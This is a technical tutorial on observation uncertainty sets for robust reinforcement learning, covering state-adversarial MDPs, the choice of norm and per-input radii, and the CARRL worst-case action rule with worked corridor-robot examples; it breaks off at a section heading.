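# Describing observation uncertainty in reinforcement learning: norm balls, per-dimension and probabilistic sets, and models of other agents' behaviour

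## What an observation uncertainty set is and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. The agent bases each action on an observation, which can be wrong. Sensors are noisy, the software that estimates positions from sensor data makes errors, and somebody may tamper with the signal. An observation uncertainty set specifies precisely how wrong the observations can be. The agent has to withstand every error inside the set, and the designer ignores errors outside it.

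### The decision problem, with and without errors

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with good Q-values can take the action with the highest one.

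For example, a robot might be driving down a corridor while a pedestrian walks towards its path. The state consists of the pedestrian's distance from the path, y, in metres, and speed towards it, v, in metres per second. The robot will draw level with the pedestrian in two seconds, when the gap will be y − 2v, and a gap under half a metre is a collision. The robot can drive straight on or make a detour. The detour has a Q-value of 7 in every state, while driving straight has a Q-value of 10 if the gap will be at least half a metre and −50 if it will be smaller. The robot measures y = 2.0 and v = 0.5, calculates a gap of 1.0 metre, and drives straight on. If the true values are 1.8 and 0.7, the gap is 0.4 metres and the robot hits the pedestrian.

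*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this situation its usual mathematical form, the state-adversarial MDP. For each true state s, the paper adds to the MDP a set B(s) of observations the agent might receive there. An attacker ν replaces s with some ν(s) in B(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. In the corridor, ν turns (1.8, 0.7) into (2.0, 0.5), but the pedestrian keeps walking at 0.7 metres per second.

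The attacker need not be a person. It can equally stand for the worst case of measurement noise or estimation error. This is a harsher assumption than the one in a partially observable MDP, the common model of imperfect sensing, which fixes in advance how probable each observation is in each state. The state-adversarial MDP has no probabilities inside B(s), only the worst point. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst attacker satisfies

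V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a) + γV(s′)].

The false observation ŝ enters this formula only through the policy. Rewards and transitions still depend on the true state s, so all the damage comes from badly chosen actions. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) calls the difference between a state's ordinary value and its value under the worst attacker the "robustness gap".

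### Testing, training and acting

In a test, the set B(s) limits which observations a simulated attacker may report in state s. If the attacker could report any state, the test would be trivial. Given B(s), finding the worst attacker for a finished policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* by training a second agent to act as the attacker. This agent's state is s, its action is to choose an observation from B(s), and its reward is the negative of the tested agent's reward.

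The damage from observation errors depends on how hard the attacker searches the set, as well as on the set's limit. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with errors of up to 0.10 in every dimension of the state. For controllers trained with the standard algorithm PPO, random errors of that size reduced the average discounted return of 421 by 39 points. The strongest of four attackers reduced it by 254 points with the same set. A claim that a policy is robust within a given set therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacker was used to test it.

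In training, the set marks out the observations that ought to lead to similar actions. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues supplies the reason. They proved that the largest loss an attacker can cause is at most a constant α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities anywhere in B(s), with

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest absolute reward.

The bound motivates a training penalty on such changes, but it is a weak guarantee. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point.

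The penalty helped in practice. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the strongest of five attacks cut the reward of an ordinary PPO agent from 3,168 to 733, and that of an agent trained with the penalty from 3,523 to 1,403. A year later, the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues reduced the reward of agents trained with the penalty even further, so the older figures overstate how well such agents withstand attacks. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent and attacker in alternation, which is another way to use the set in training.

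A set can also serve while the agent is acting. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the trained Q-values alone and changed the rule for using them. For every action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value over all states in a set around its observation, and then takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

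chosen action = argmax over a of [min over s in B(ŝ) of Q(s, a)].

If the robot in the corridor has an uncertainty set of ±0.2 metres and ±0.2 metres per second around its measurement of (2.0, 0.5), the worst point in the set is (1.8, 0.7). Driving straight is worth −50 there and the detour is worth 7, so the robot takes the detour. With a neural network, the exact minimum value over the set takes too long to compute, so Everett and colleagues replaced it with a guaranteed lower bound that is quick to calculate.

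An uncertainty set can protect an agent more when it is used to choose actions than when it is used in training. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained agents 500 times on a small grid with a prize and a bomb, then ran each set of learned Q-values under both the ordinary rule and the worst-case rule. They scored every agent by its lowest return across 21 trained attackers and a run with no attack. The worst-case rule did better in 90 percent of the runs for Q-values learned with worst-case reasoning, and in 76 percent for Q-values learned with the ordinary update. When both agents acted by the worst-case rule, the one that had also learned with worst-case reasoning did better in only 65 percent. Most of the protection came from how the agent chose its actions, so a designer cannot count on getting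 robustness from training alone and then deploying the ordinary rule, which takes less computation.

### The attacker's set and the defender's set

The attacker knows the true state s and picks an observation ŝ near it, so the attacker's set is centred at s. The defender has only ŝ and must work out which true states could have produced it, so the defender's set is centred at ŝ. If the set has the same symmetric shape and radius everywhere, a defender who knows the radius never leaves out the true state. With a radius of 0.2 metres, for example, s lies within 0.2 metres of ŝ whenever ŝ lies within 0.2 metres of s. Most of the literature uses sets of this kind. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that the usual set allows the same maximum error in every dimension.

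When the radius depends on the state, a set built around the observation can miss the true state. Suppose a robot's camera misjudges a pedestrian's distance by up to 10 percent of the true distance. A pedestrian 10 metres away may then appear at 9. If the robot uses 10 percent of its reading as the radius, it gets 0.9 metres and considers distances from 8.1 to 9.9 metres, which excludes the true distance. The correct set contains every state that could have led to the observation, that is, every s for which ŝ lies in B(s). Here that set runs from 8.2 to 10 metres and is not symmetric around the reading.

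To build that set, the defender needs the radius at every candidate state. This is easy for a camera with a known error curve. It is harder for the sets of Chen and colleagues, because the radius depends on how sensitive the policy is at the true state. Their procedure reads the true state from the simulator at every step and computes the radius there. They propose this only for evaluation, where it is legitimate. A robot in a corridor cannot read its true state, so it would have to compute a radius for each candidate or use the largest radius that any of them could have.

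The two sets may also differ on purpose. Everett and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender separate radii and used the defender's to set how cautious the agent should be, but their guarantees assume that the radii are equal.

### Coverage and conservatism

Coverage and conservatism measure how well a defender's set works. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true state. Conservatism is the performance the agent loses by guarding against cases that do not occur, for example by detouring around a pedestrian who was never going to come close.

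Both tend to rise with the radius. Assume the robot's errors in y and v are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the radius is ε for both y and v, the gap at the worst point in the set is 3ε smaller than the measured gap (ε from the position and 2ε from two seconds of extra speed). The robot therefore drives straight only if it measures a gap of at least 0.5 + 3ε.

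| Radius ε (metres, and metres per second) | Coverage | Measured gap needed to drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.8 m |
| 0.2 | 91% | 1.1 m |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 1.4 m |

A larger set contains the smaller one, so as the radius grows, coverage cannot fall and the worst-case value of an action cannot rise. Each increase in the table makes the robot turn aside for harmless pedestrians up to 0.3 metres farther away, which lowers its return by 3 points. The first increase raises coverage by 44 percentage points and the second by only 8.

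A set with low coverage can still come with a low risk of collision, because many of the errors outside the set are harmless, such as when the pedestrian is further away than the robot measured. With a radius of 0.1 and a measured gap of exactly 0.8 metres, the set fails to cover 53 percent of cases, but the true gap is too small in only about 9 percent.

A worst-case rule can make agents so cautious that the harm outweighs the protection. In the grid experiment of Venkatesh and colleagues, agents using this rule averaged a return of −687 when nobody was attacking them, compared with about 7 for ordinary Q-learning. Their uncertainty sets typically still contained three or four cells, often including one next to the bomb, and many agents wandered until the time limit. In 268 of the 500 runs, the condition without an attacker produced the lowest return of any condition.

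### A wrong observation or a different world

Another kind of uncertainty set contains transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, the agent observes the true state, but the environment may follow any transition probabilities in a given set. The agent prepares for the worst of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend this model for changes in physical parameters such as mass or length. In the corridor, it suits the case where the robot correctly measures a pedestrian's speed as 0.5 metres per second and the pedestrian then speeds up.

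The two kinds of error can lead to the same collision. A pedestrian who was walking at 0.7 metres per second all along and one who accelerates to an average of 0.7 arrive at the same spot, but a better sensor helps only in the first case. The agent's options also differ. In a robust MDP it knows its current state and can choose an action for that state alone, whereas with uncertain observations it must choose one action for all the states that could correspond to what it observes.

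This makes observation errors harder to handle in theory. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, report that a robust MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary (the same rule at every step) and deterministic if the uncertainty for each state and action is independent of the rest. Robust value iteration finds this policy. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary sets of transition probabilities, so the difficulty of solving a robust MDP also depends on the shape of the set.

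### Why there may be no best policy

Zhang and colleagues proved that a state-adversarial MDP does not always have an optimal stationary policy, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Their example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". In state 1 only moving on earns a reward, and in states 2 and 3 only staying does. The attacker may report any state as any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

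The obvious policy is worth 100 from every state without an attacker but 0 with one, because the attacker can always make the agent take the wrong action. A policy that always stays is worth 0 from state 1 and 100 from the other two. A policy that flips a coin at every step ignores the observation and is worth 50 everywhere. No policy is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 and more than 0 from state 1, because to get 100 from states 2 and 3 the agent must stay whatever it observes, and then it never leaves state 1.

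The conflict remains even when policies remember all past observations and actions, as *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) shows with essentially the same example. To earn anything from state 1, such a policy must at some point try moving on after a run of "state 1" reports. If the episode starts in state 3, an attacker can produce the same reports, and the agent then gives up a reward it was sure of. For finite problems with bounded rewards, there is still a best worst-case policy for a given distribution of starting states. "Optimal" therefore has a meaning only once the designer has specified how likely each starting state is.

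The conflict in the example comes entirely from the uncertainty set. If the attacker could make states 2 and 3 look like each other but not like state 1, the obvious policy would again have value 100 from every state. A designer who enlarges B(s) decides which situations the agent must treat alike. In the corridor, if the set is wide enough that a pedestrian about to step in front of the robot can be mistaken for one walking away, the robot must respond to both in the same way.

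## Choosing a norm and a radius for each dimension

Designers usually specify an observation uncertainty set as a ball around a centre. They choose a norm, which combines the errors in several inputs into a single size, and a radius, which limits that size. The corridor robot's set of ±0.2 metres and ±0.2 metres per second was a ball of this kind. The two limits were equal only to keep the arithmetic short, and a real robot would rarely measure distance and speed with numerically equal errors.

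### What the L1, L2 and L∞ balls assume

Let e = (e₁, …, eₙ) be the error, with one entry for each number the agent receives. The Lp norm of e is (|e₁|ᵖ + … + |eₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p is at least 1. Three cases cover nearly all practical use:

- L1: ‖e‖₁ = |e₁| + … + |eₙ|
- L2: ‖e‖₂ = √(e₁² + … + eₙ²)
- L∞: ‖e‖∞ = the largest of |e₁|, …, |eₙ|

The ball of radius ε contains every error whose norm is at most ε. With two sensors, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball a disc and the L∞ ball a square. All three extend exactly ε along each axis, so each allows an error of up to ε in one sensor when the others are right. The norms differ in how large the errors can be when several sensors are wrong at once.

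The L∞ ball limits each sensor's error separately. It suits separate instruments that each have a guaranteed accuracy, and it includes the case where all of them reach their limits at once in the most harmful combination. The L1 ball limits the sum of the sensors' errors, so a larger error in one leaves less for the rest. It suits an attacker who can do only a certain total amount of tampering. The L2 ball limits the length of the error vector, which suits a tracker that locates a pedestrian to within 0.2 metres in any direction. A square of ±0.2 metres would also include errors of 0.28 metres at its corners, which such a tracker never makes.

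The difference between the norm balls grows with the number of inputs. Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, has 17 inputs, and Zhang and colleagues attacked it with an L∞ radius of 0.05, which allows all 17 to be wrong by 0.05 at once. With the same radius, 17 equal errors can be at most about 0.012 each in an L2 ball and 0.003 each in an L1 ball. A designer who switches norms therefore has to choose the radius again.

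Engineers who calculate safe loads for structures face the same choice. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (Bleyer and Leclère, 2022) calls the L∞ ball the most conservative of these sets because it ignores any correlation between the uncertain quantities. It also describes a compromise called the budget set, in which no error may exceed its own limit and at most k errors may reach their limits at once. This set is the L1 ball when k = 1 and the L∞ ball when k equals the number of uncertain quantities. A designer who expects no more than two of a robot's 17 sensors to fail at once could set k = 2.

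Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use L∞. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the typical choice for attacks on observations, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* also allows L2. L∞ is the cautious default because, for a given radius, its ball contains the L1 and L2 balls. That caution makes the agent perform worse when the extra corners contain errors that never happen.

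### Why one radius is not enough

Everett and colleagues point out that a scalar radius makes sense for images because all pixels are on the same scale. A robot's observation, however, may mix metres, metres per second, radians and torques. Any norm then adds or compares numbers that have no common unit, so the result depends on the units chosen for each quantity. With a scalar radius of 0.2, a pedestrian's distance can be wrong by 20 centimetres if the input is in metres, but only by 2 millimetres if it is in centimetres.

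In their own cartpole experiments, Everett and colleagues used one scalar radius for all four of the agent's inputs: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent pushes the cart left or right to balance the pole on it. At a radius of 0.1, the cart may be 10 centimetres from where it appears to be, and the pole's angle may be off by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. The attempt fails when the pole leans 12 degrees, so the same radius allows a modest error in position but an error in angle of about half the distance to failure. This does no harm in a simulation where the attacker uses the same scalar, but real sensors would have errors in these proportions only by coincidence.

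Some inputs have no error. In Everett and colleagues' pedestrian task, the observation includes the robot's goal and size, which the robot has stored and does not need to measure. A scalar radius allows for error in these inputs too, so the robot has to prepare for its goal being somewhere else. Shrinking the radius to suit these inputs would exclude real errors in the other inputs.

Equal errors in different inputs can also have very different effects. Chen and colleagues took a trained controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one input at a time. Without errors, the average reward was 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle barely changed the average (3,584), while the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. An error of 0.2 was most damaging in the torso's height, where it reduced the average to 2,169.

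These figures measure the controller's sensitivity, not the sensors' accuracy. Angular velocity might be both the input where errors do the most harm and the one the robot measures most accurately. In a defender's set, the radii should reflect sensor accuracy, because the Q-values already account for sensitivity. Radii based on the policy's sensitivity serve a different purpose, covered in a later section.

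### A radius for every input

Everett and colleagues replace the scalar by a vector ε = (ε₁, …, εₙ) and divide each error by its own limit before taking the norm:

B(s₀, ε) = all states s with ‖(s − s₀) ⊘ ε‖ₚ ≤ 1,

where ⊘ means division entry by entry. After the division, each entry is a fraction of what that input is allowed, so the units have gone and the norm can combine the fractions. Suppose the corridor robot's limits are 0.2 metres for distance and 0.1 metres per second for speed. An error of 0.1 in both then becomes (0.5, 1). Its L∞ norm is 1, which is just inside the set. Its L2 norm is 1.12 and its L1 norm 1.5, so the other two sets exclude it.

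An input that the agent knows exactly gets εᵢ = 0, which would mean dividing by zero. The full definition avoids this by replacing ε with slightly larger values and taking the limit as they shrink towards ε. Any nonzero error in that input, divided by an ever smaller number, eventually exceeds 1, so the set excludes it. An error of exactly zero stays zero when divided, so it is the only error the set allows in that input, and the set is flat in that direction.

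The same set can be written without division as all points s₀ + ε ⊙ y with ‖y‖ₚ ≤ 1, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) used this form for image classifiers in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*. With two inputs, unequal radii turn the square into a rectangle and the disc into an ellipse. The budget set can be scaled in the same way. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) divides each error by its limit before counting it against the budget.

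In the pedestrian experiments, Everett and colleagues gave a nonzero radius only to the other agent's x and y position. The radius was 0 for every other dimension, including the other agent's velocity. This matched their simulation, which disturbed only position. On a real robot, a zero radius for velocity would probably be a mistake, because the robot would estimate velocity from successive position readings, so errors in position would cause errors in velocity.

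### Scalar radii and normalised inputs

Many papers use a scalar radius but still treat inputs differently, because their agents receive normalised inputs. Normalising usually means subtracting an input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the states met in training. Zhang and colleagues applied the L∞ norm to the normalised states of simulated robots, with radii from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a robot arm. For Atari games, they scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and used a radius of 1/255, or one step of brightness.

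A scalar radius in normalised units corresponds to a different radius for each input in physical units. If input i has standard deviation σᵢ, a normalised error of ε is a physical error of ε × σᵢ. Suppose that during the corridor robot's training, the standard deviations were 2 metres for the pedestrian's distance, 0.5 metres per second for the speed, and 3 metres for the position of the robot's goal. A scalar radius of 0.1 then allows errors of up to 0.2 metres, 0.05 metres per second and 0.3 metres. The first two might be reasonable, but the third is wrong because the robot knows where its goal is.

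The example shows why normalisation alone is not enough to set the radii. A standard deviation over training states measures how much a quantity varies between situations, which is not necessarily related to how accurately a sensor measures it. A designer who has physical radii should divide each one by σᵢ to convert it to the units of the network's normalised inputs. In the example, radii of 0.2 metres, 0.2 metres per second and 0 become (0.1, 0.4, 0).

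The conversion must use the same means and standard deviations as the network. Some training programs keep updating these statistics, and if the updates continue after deployment, the physical error represented by a fixed normalised radius gradually changes. Normalisation can also distort comparisons between agents. Two agents trained on the same robot may visit different states and so have different standard deviations, in which case a test at "ε = 0.1" exposes them to different physical errors.

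### From the set to an action: CARRL

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, an algorithm based on the worst-case rule, argmax over a of min over s of Q(s, a). The designer first trains a deep Q-network on observations without errors. This neural network takes an observation and outputs one Q-value per action. At each step, CARRL calculates a lower bound on every action's Q-value over the set of possible states and takes the action with the highest bound. Everett and colleagues later added guarantees.

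Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete because of the network's ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Without the ReLUs, the Q-value would be a linear function of the observation, and its minimum would be easy to find.

#### Replacing each ReLU with a line

CARRL works out the lowest and highest values, l and u, that each z can take while the inputs vary within their limits. If l is positive, the unit passes z on unchanged throughout the set. If u is negative, the output is always 0. A unit with l below 0 and u above it is undecided, and CARRL encloses it between two parallel lines:

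u/(u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l).

To get a lower bound on Q, the method replaces each undecided unit with its lower line if the unit raises Q and its upper line if the unit reduces Q. This gives one linear function per action, A·s + Γ, which is at most Q(s, a) for every s in the set. The vector A holds a slope for each input, and Γ is the constant term.

A network with two units is enough to follow the calculation. Let

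Q = ReLU(s₁ + s₂) − ReLU(s₁ − 2s₂),

with the observation (2, 1), the radius vector (0.5, 1) and the L∞ norm. The first sum lies between 1.5 and 4.5, so its unit passes it on. The second lies between −2.5 and 2.5, so its unit is undecided and the lines have slope 0.5. This unit reduces Q, so CARRL takes the upper line, 0.5 × (s₁ − 2s₂ + 2.5). Subtracting that from s₁ + s₂ leaves the bound 0.5s₁ + 2s₂ − 1.25, which means A = (0.5, 2) and Γ = −1.25.

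#### Finding the lowest point

The remaining task is to minimise A·s + Γ over the set around the observation ŝ. CARRL substitutes s = ŝ + ε ⊙ y, where y lies in the ordinary unit ball:

min of A·s + Γ = A·ŝ + Γ + min over ‖y‖ₚ ≤ 1 of (ε ⊙ A)·y
= A·ŝ + Γ − ‖ε ⊙ A‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The last line uses Hölder's inequality, which implies that (ε ⊙ A)·y is at least −‖ε ⊙ A‖_q when ‖y‖ₚ ≤ 1. Some y in the ball always attains this bound. The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm, and the norms that define the three sets all have simple duals.

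| Uncertainty set | Amount subtracted | The error that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Sum of radius × slope over all inputs (L1 norm) | Every input at its limit, in the harmful direction |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squares of radius × slope (L2 norm) | Errors in all inputs, larger where radius × slope is larger |
| L1 | Largest single radius × slope (L∞ norm) | The whole budget on the most harmful input |

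"Slope" here means the absolute value of the slope. A budget set that lets k errors reach their limits subtracts the k largest products of radius and slope. In every case, this product determines how much an input matters, so a very inaccurate sensor does little harm if the Q-value hardly depends on its reading.

In the two-unit network, A·ŝ + Γ is 1.75, and subtracting 0.25 + 2 for the L∞ set gives a bound of −0.5. The true minimum of Q over the set is 0, at s₂ = 0, so the bound is valid but a little low. A later section covers how much this looseness matters in practice. A simpler method subtracts the highest output of the second unit from the lowest output of the first, which gives 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. Liu and colleagues calculate both bounds at every layer and keep the tighter one, since neither method is always better.

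The final formula is quick to evaluate. On one desktop processor, CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds to choose an action in the cartpole task, compared with 0.24 for the plain network. In the pedestrian task, with 11 actions and a larger network, it took 1.85 milliseconds, compared with 0.30. The choice of norm adds almost no time, because L1, L2 and L∞ sets all need only one pass over the slopes. In Bleyer and Leclère's structural calculations, by contrast, an L2 set leads to a harder optimisation problem than an L1 or L∞ set.

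CARRL's first step is less precise for L1 and L2 sets because it computes the ranges l and u as if each input could reach its limit independently, which is true only of the L∞ set. For the smaller sets, the ranges are too wide, so more units than necessary count as undecided. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) removes this problem by applying the dual-norm formula to the units of every layer as well as to the output. It uses a scalar radius, but extending it to a radius vector only requires putting ε ⊙ A inside the norm.

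The best tools for verifying neural networks still rely on linear bounds of this type, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). Current tools no longer fix both lines at the same slope. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bound, and a designer implementing CARRL today could use it in place of the parallel lines. The dual-norm step predates these methods and does not depend on neural networks. *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) quotes a general theorem by Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim for sets of the form ‖Me‖ ≤ Δ, where M is any invertible matrix. A radius vector without zeros corresponds to a diagonal M with entries 1/εᵢ.

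The approach needs a finite list of actions because it compares one bound per action. Everett and colleagues show that it also works for discrete-action algorithms that learn a policy directly, with the network's score for each action replacing the Q-value. They leave continuous actions, such as motor torques, as an open question.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose the corridor robot has three inputs: the pedestrian's distance, the pedestrian's speed and the position of the robot's goal. The radius is 0.2 for distance, 0.4 for speed and 0 for the goal position, which has no uncertainty. The Q-values of two actions are linear near the current observation, so the bounds are exact. At that observation, action 1 has a value of 1.0 and slopes (3, 0.5, 1), and action 2 has a value of 0.8 and slopes (0.5, 0.5, 4).

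An agent that trusts its observation takes action 1. For the worst-case rule, multiplying each slope by its radius gives (0.6, 0.2, 0) for action 1 and (0.1, 0.2, 0) for action 2. With an L∞ set, the value of action 1 can drop by 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2, and the value of action 2 can drop by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5, so the agent takes action 2. Action 2's large slope of 4 has no effect because the goal's position cannot be wrong.

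With a scalar radius of 0.4, the largest of the three, action 1 loses 1.8 because its slopes add up to 4.5, and action 2 loses 2.0 because its slopes add up to 5. The agent goes back to action 1.

| Uncertainty set | Worst case, action 1 | Worst case, action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | Action 1 |
| L∞, ε = (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | Action 2 |
| L2, ε = (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 0.37 | 0.58 | Action 2 |
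| L1, ε = (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | Action 2 |
| L∞, scalar 0.4 | −0.80 | −1.20 | Action 1 |
| L2, scalar 0.4 | −0.28 | −0.82 | Action 1 |
| L1, scalar 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.80 | Action 1 |

The scalar set makes the agent less safe, even though it contains every error in the correct set and many more. The agent gives up action 2 to protect itself against an error in the goal's position that cannot occur, and takes the action that a real error in the pedestrian's distance can ruin. Tuning the scalar by trial and error would not help, because no setting leads to action 2. With an L∞ set of scalar radius ε, the worst case is 1.0 − 4.5ε for the other action and 0.8 − 5ε for action 2, and the first is higher for every ε. The same holds for L1 and L2.

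In this example, the norm changes the worst-case values but not which action the agent chooses. It can change the chosen action when one action depends heavily on a single input and another depends moderately on several. Suppose two actions have equal value, with products (0.6, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). An L1 set subtracts 0.6 from the first and 0.25 from the second, so the agent takes the second. An L∞ set subtracts 0.6 from the first and 0.75 from the second, so the agent takes the first.

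### The certificate

CARRL also provides a limit on how much the chosen action can fall short of the best one. Let s be the true state, a* the best action there and a′ the action CARRL chose. Then

0 ≤ Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′) ≤ (highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of a′).

CARRL calculates the upper bounds the same way as the lower ones. The inequality holds because s is in the set, so the best action's Q-value at s cannot exceed the highest upper bound, and the chosen action's Q-value at s cannot be less than its lower bound. The agent can therefore calculate the certificate without knowing the true state or the best action.

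With the L∞ set in the example, action 1 could be worth up to 1.8 and action 2 is worth at least 0.5, so the certificate for action 2 is 1.3, although the largest loss that can occur is 0.7. The certificate is too large because it combines the highest value of action 1, which requires the pedestrian to be farther away than measured, with the lowest value of action 2, which requires the pedestrian to be closer. Bounding the difference between the two Q-values directly would avoid this. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* does so for classifiers by subtracting one output's final weights from the other's before calculating the bound.

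By the same calculation, action 1 can lose at most 0.3 compared with action 2, whereas action 2 can lose 0.7 compared with action 1. An agent minimising its largest possible regret would therefore choose action 1. The worst-case rule chooses action 2 because its value never falls below 0.5, while the value of action 1 can fall to 0.2. For a robot near pedestrians, the worst-case value is usually the right criterion, but the designer should know that the certificate measures the largest possible regret, which the rule does not minimise.

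The guarantee holds only if the true state is in the set and the learned Q-values are correct. If the radius is too small, the set may exclude the true state, and the certificate can't be relied on. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-function exactly, though they acknowledge that a real network will not. If every learned value is within δ of the correct one, the lower bounds fall by δ and the upper bounds rise by δ, so the certificate grows by 2δ. The choice of action stays the same because all the lower bounds move together. But δ is usually unknown, and the network may be far less accurate in states that were rare in training, where a very cautious agent tends to end up.

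The certificate also applies only to the loss from one choice under uncertainty and does not limit the loss over a whole episode. The network learned its Q-values from clean observations, so they estimate the return if the agent observes correctly from the next step on, but the next observation may also be wrong.

### Where the radii come from

The simplest source for a radius is the sensor's datasheet. Everett and colleagues note that datasheets routinely give the standard deviation of the measurement error, and they suggest a radius of two standard deviations, a rule the next section examines. But a datasheet describes the raw sensor, and the robot often calculates the network's input from the sensor's readings. Suppose a robot measures a pedestrian's position to within 0.05 metres and estimates speed from two readings 0.1 seconds apart. The two errors can point in opposite directions,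 so the change in position can be wrong by 0.1 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second. Delay adds to the error. If a reading is 0.2 seconds old, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second has moved 0.3 metres since it was taken.

A calibration run captures such effects. The designer records the agent's observations alongside a more accurate reference, such as motion-capture data, and subtracts one from the other. This gives a sample of errors for each input as the network receives it, including the effects of delay and the estimation software. The sample represents only the conditions of the run, so radii from a bright, empty hall may be too small for a dim corridor full of people.

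For deliberate tampering, neither source is enough. Lütjens and colleagues mention sensor readings sent over an insecure messaging system such as ROS, which many robots use to pass data between components. An attacker who can rewrite those messages can introduce errors larger than the sensor's own. The limit is then the largest change the robot would fail to detect. If it compares the camera's distance with a separate laser scanner and rejects readings that differ by more than half a metre, an attacker who controls only the camera can shift the distance by about half a metre plus the scanner's own error. A check that only rejects sudden jumps is weaker, because an attacker can move the reading a little at a time. Inputs the attacker cannot change keep the radius set for ordinary noise. If nothing limits the attacker, no finite radius is justified until the robot has a better check.

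The radius can also be calculated from the network rather than from the sensors. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) calculates the largest input error a network can tolerate and treats it as a requirement for the sensors. This is useful when choosing sensors, but it doesn't measure the error of sensors already in place.

### How a wrong unit or a forgotten input shows

CARRL accepts any nonnegative numbers as radii and returns an action, so a mistake in the radius vector does not crash the program, and the designer has to look for other symptoms.

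A radius that is too large because of a unit error is fairly easy to spot. In the example with two actions, if somebody enters the 0.2-metre radius for the pedestrian's distance as 20, thinking in centimetres, the worst cases become −59.2 and −9.4, far below any return the robot could receive. Entering a radius of 2 degrees as 2 in a network that expects radians has a similar effect, since 2 radians is about 115 degrees. The bounds become very loose for every action, and the certificate becomes enormous. The agent's choice then depends almost entirely on which action has the smallest slope in that input, so the agent appears to ignore everything else it observes.

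A radius that is too small, or zero for an input that can be wrong, is more dangerous because the agent appears to work well. If the designer forgets the distance and uses ε = (0, 0.4, 0), the worst-case values are 0.8 and 0.6. These look plausible and the certificate is small, but the agent takes action 1, whose value can fall to 0.2. Entering 0.2 for the distance when the network expects centimetres has nearly the same result. In both cases the agent behaves much like an unprotected one, and in tests without errors it earns more reward than a properly protected one.

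Two checks catch most of these mistakes. The first is to convert the radius vector back to physical units and ask someone who knows the sensors whether each number is plausible. The second is to record the product of radius and slope for each input over a few thousand observations, and to investigate any input whose product is always zero or always much larger than the others. For example, the product should be zero for the robot's goal but not for a pedestrian's speed.

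The most decisive check uses a simulator, where the true state is available. It adds realistic errors to the observations and compares CARRL's lower bound for each action with the network's Q-value at the true state. If the set contains the true state, the bound cannot exceed the Q-value. A single violation therefore proves that the set missed the true state, and the radius needs correcting for any input whose error exceeds it. The absence of violations does not prove that the set contains the true state, because a loose bound can stay below the Q-value even when the true state is outside the set. It is therefore also worth checking each input's error directly against its radius.

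## Turning noise and data into a set with known coverage

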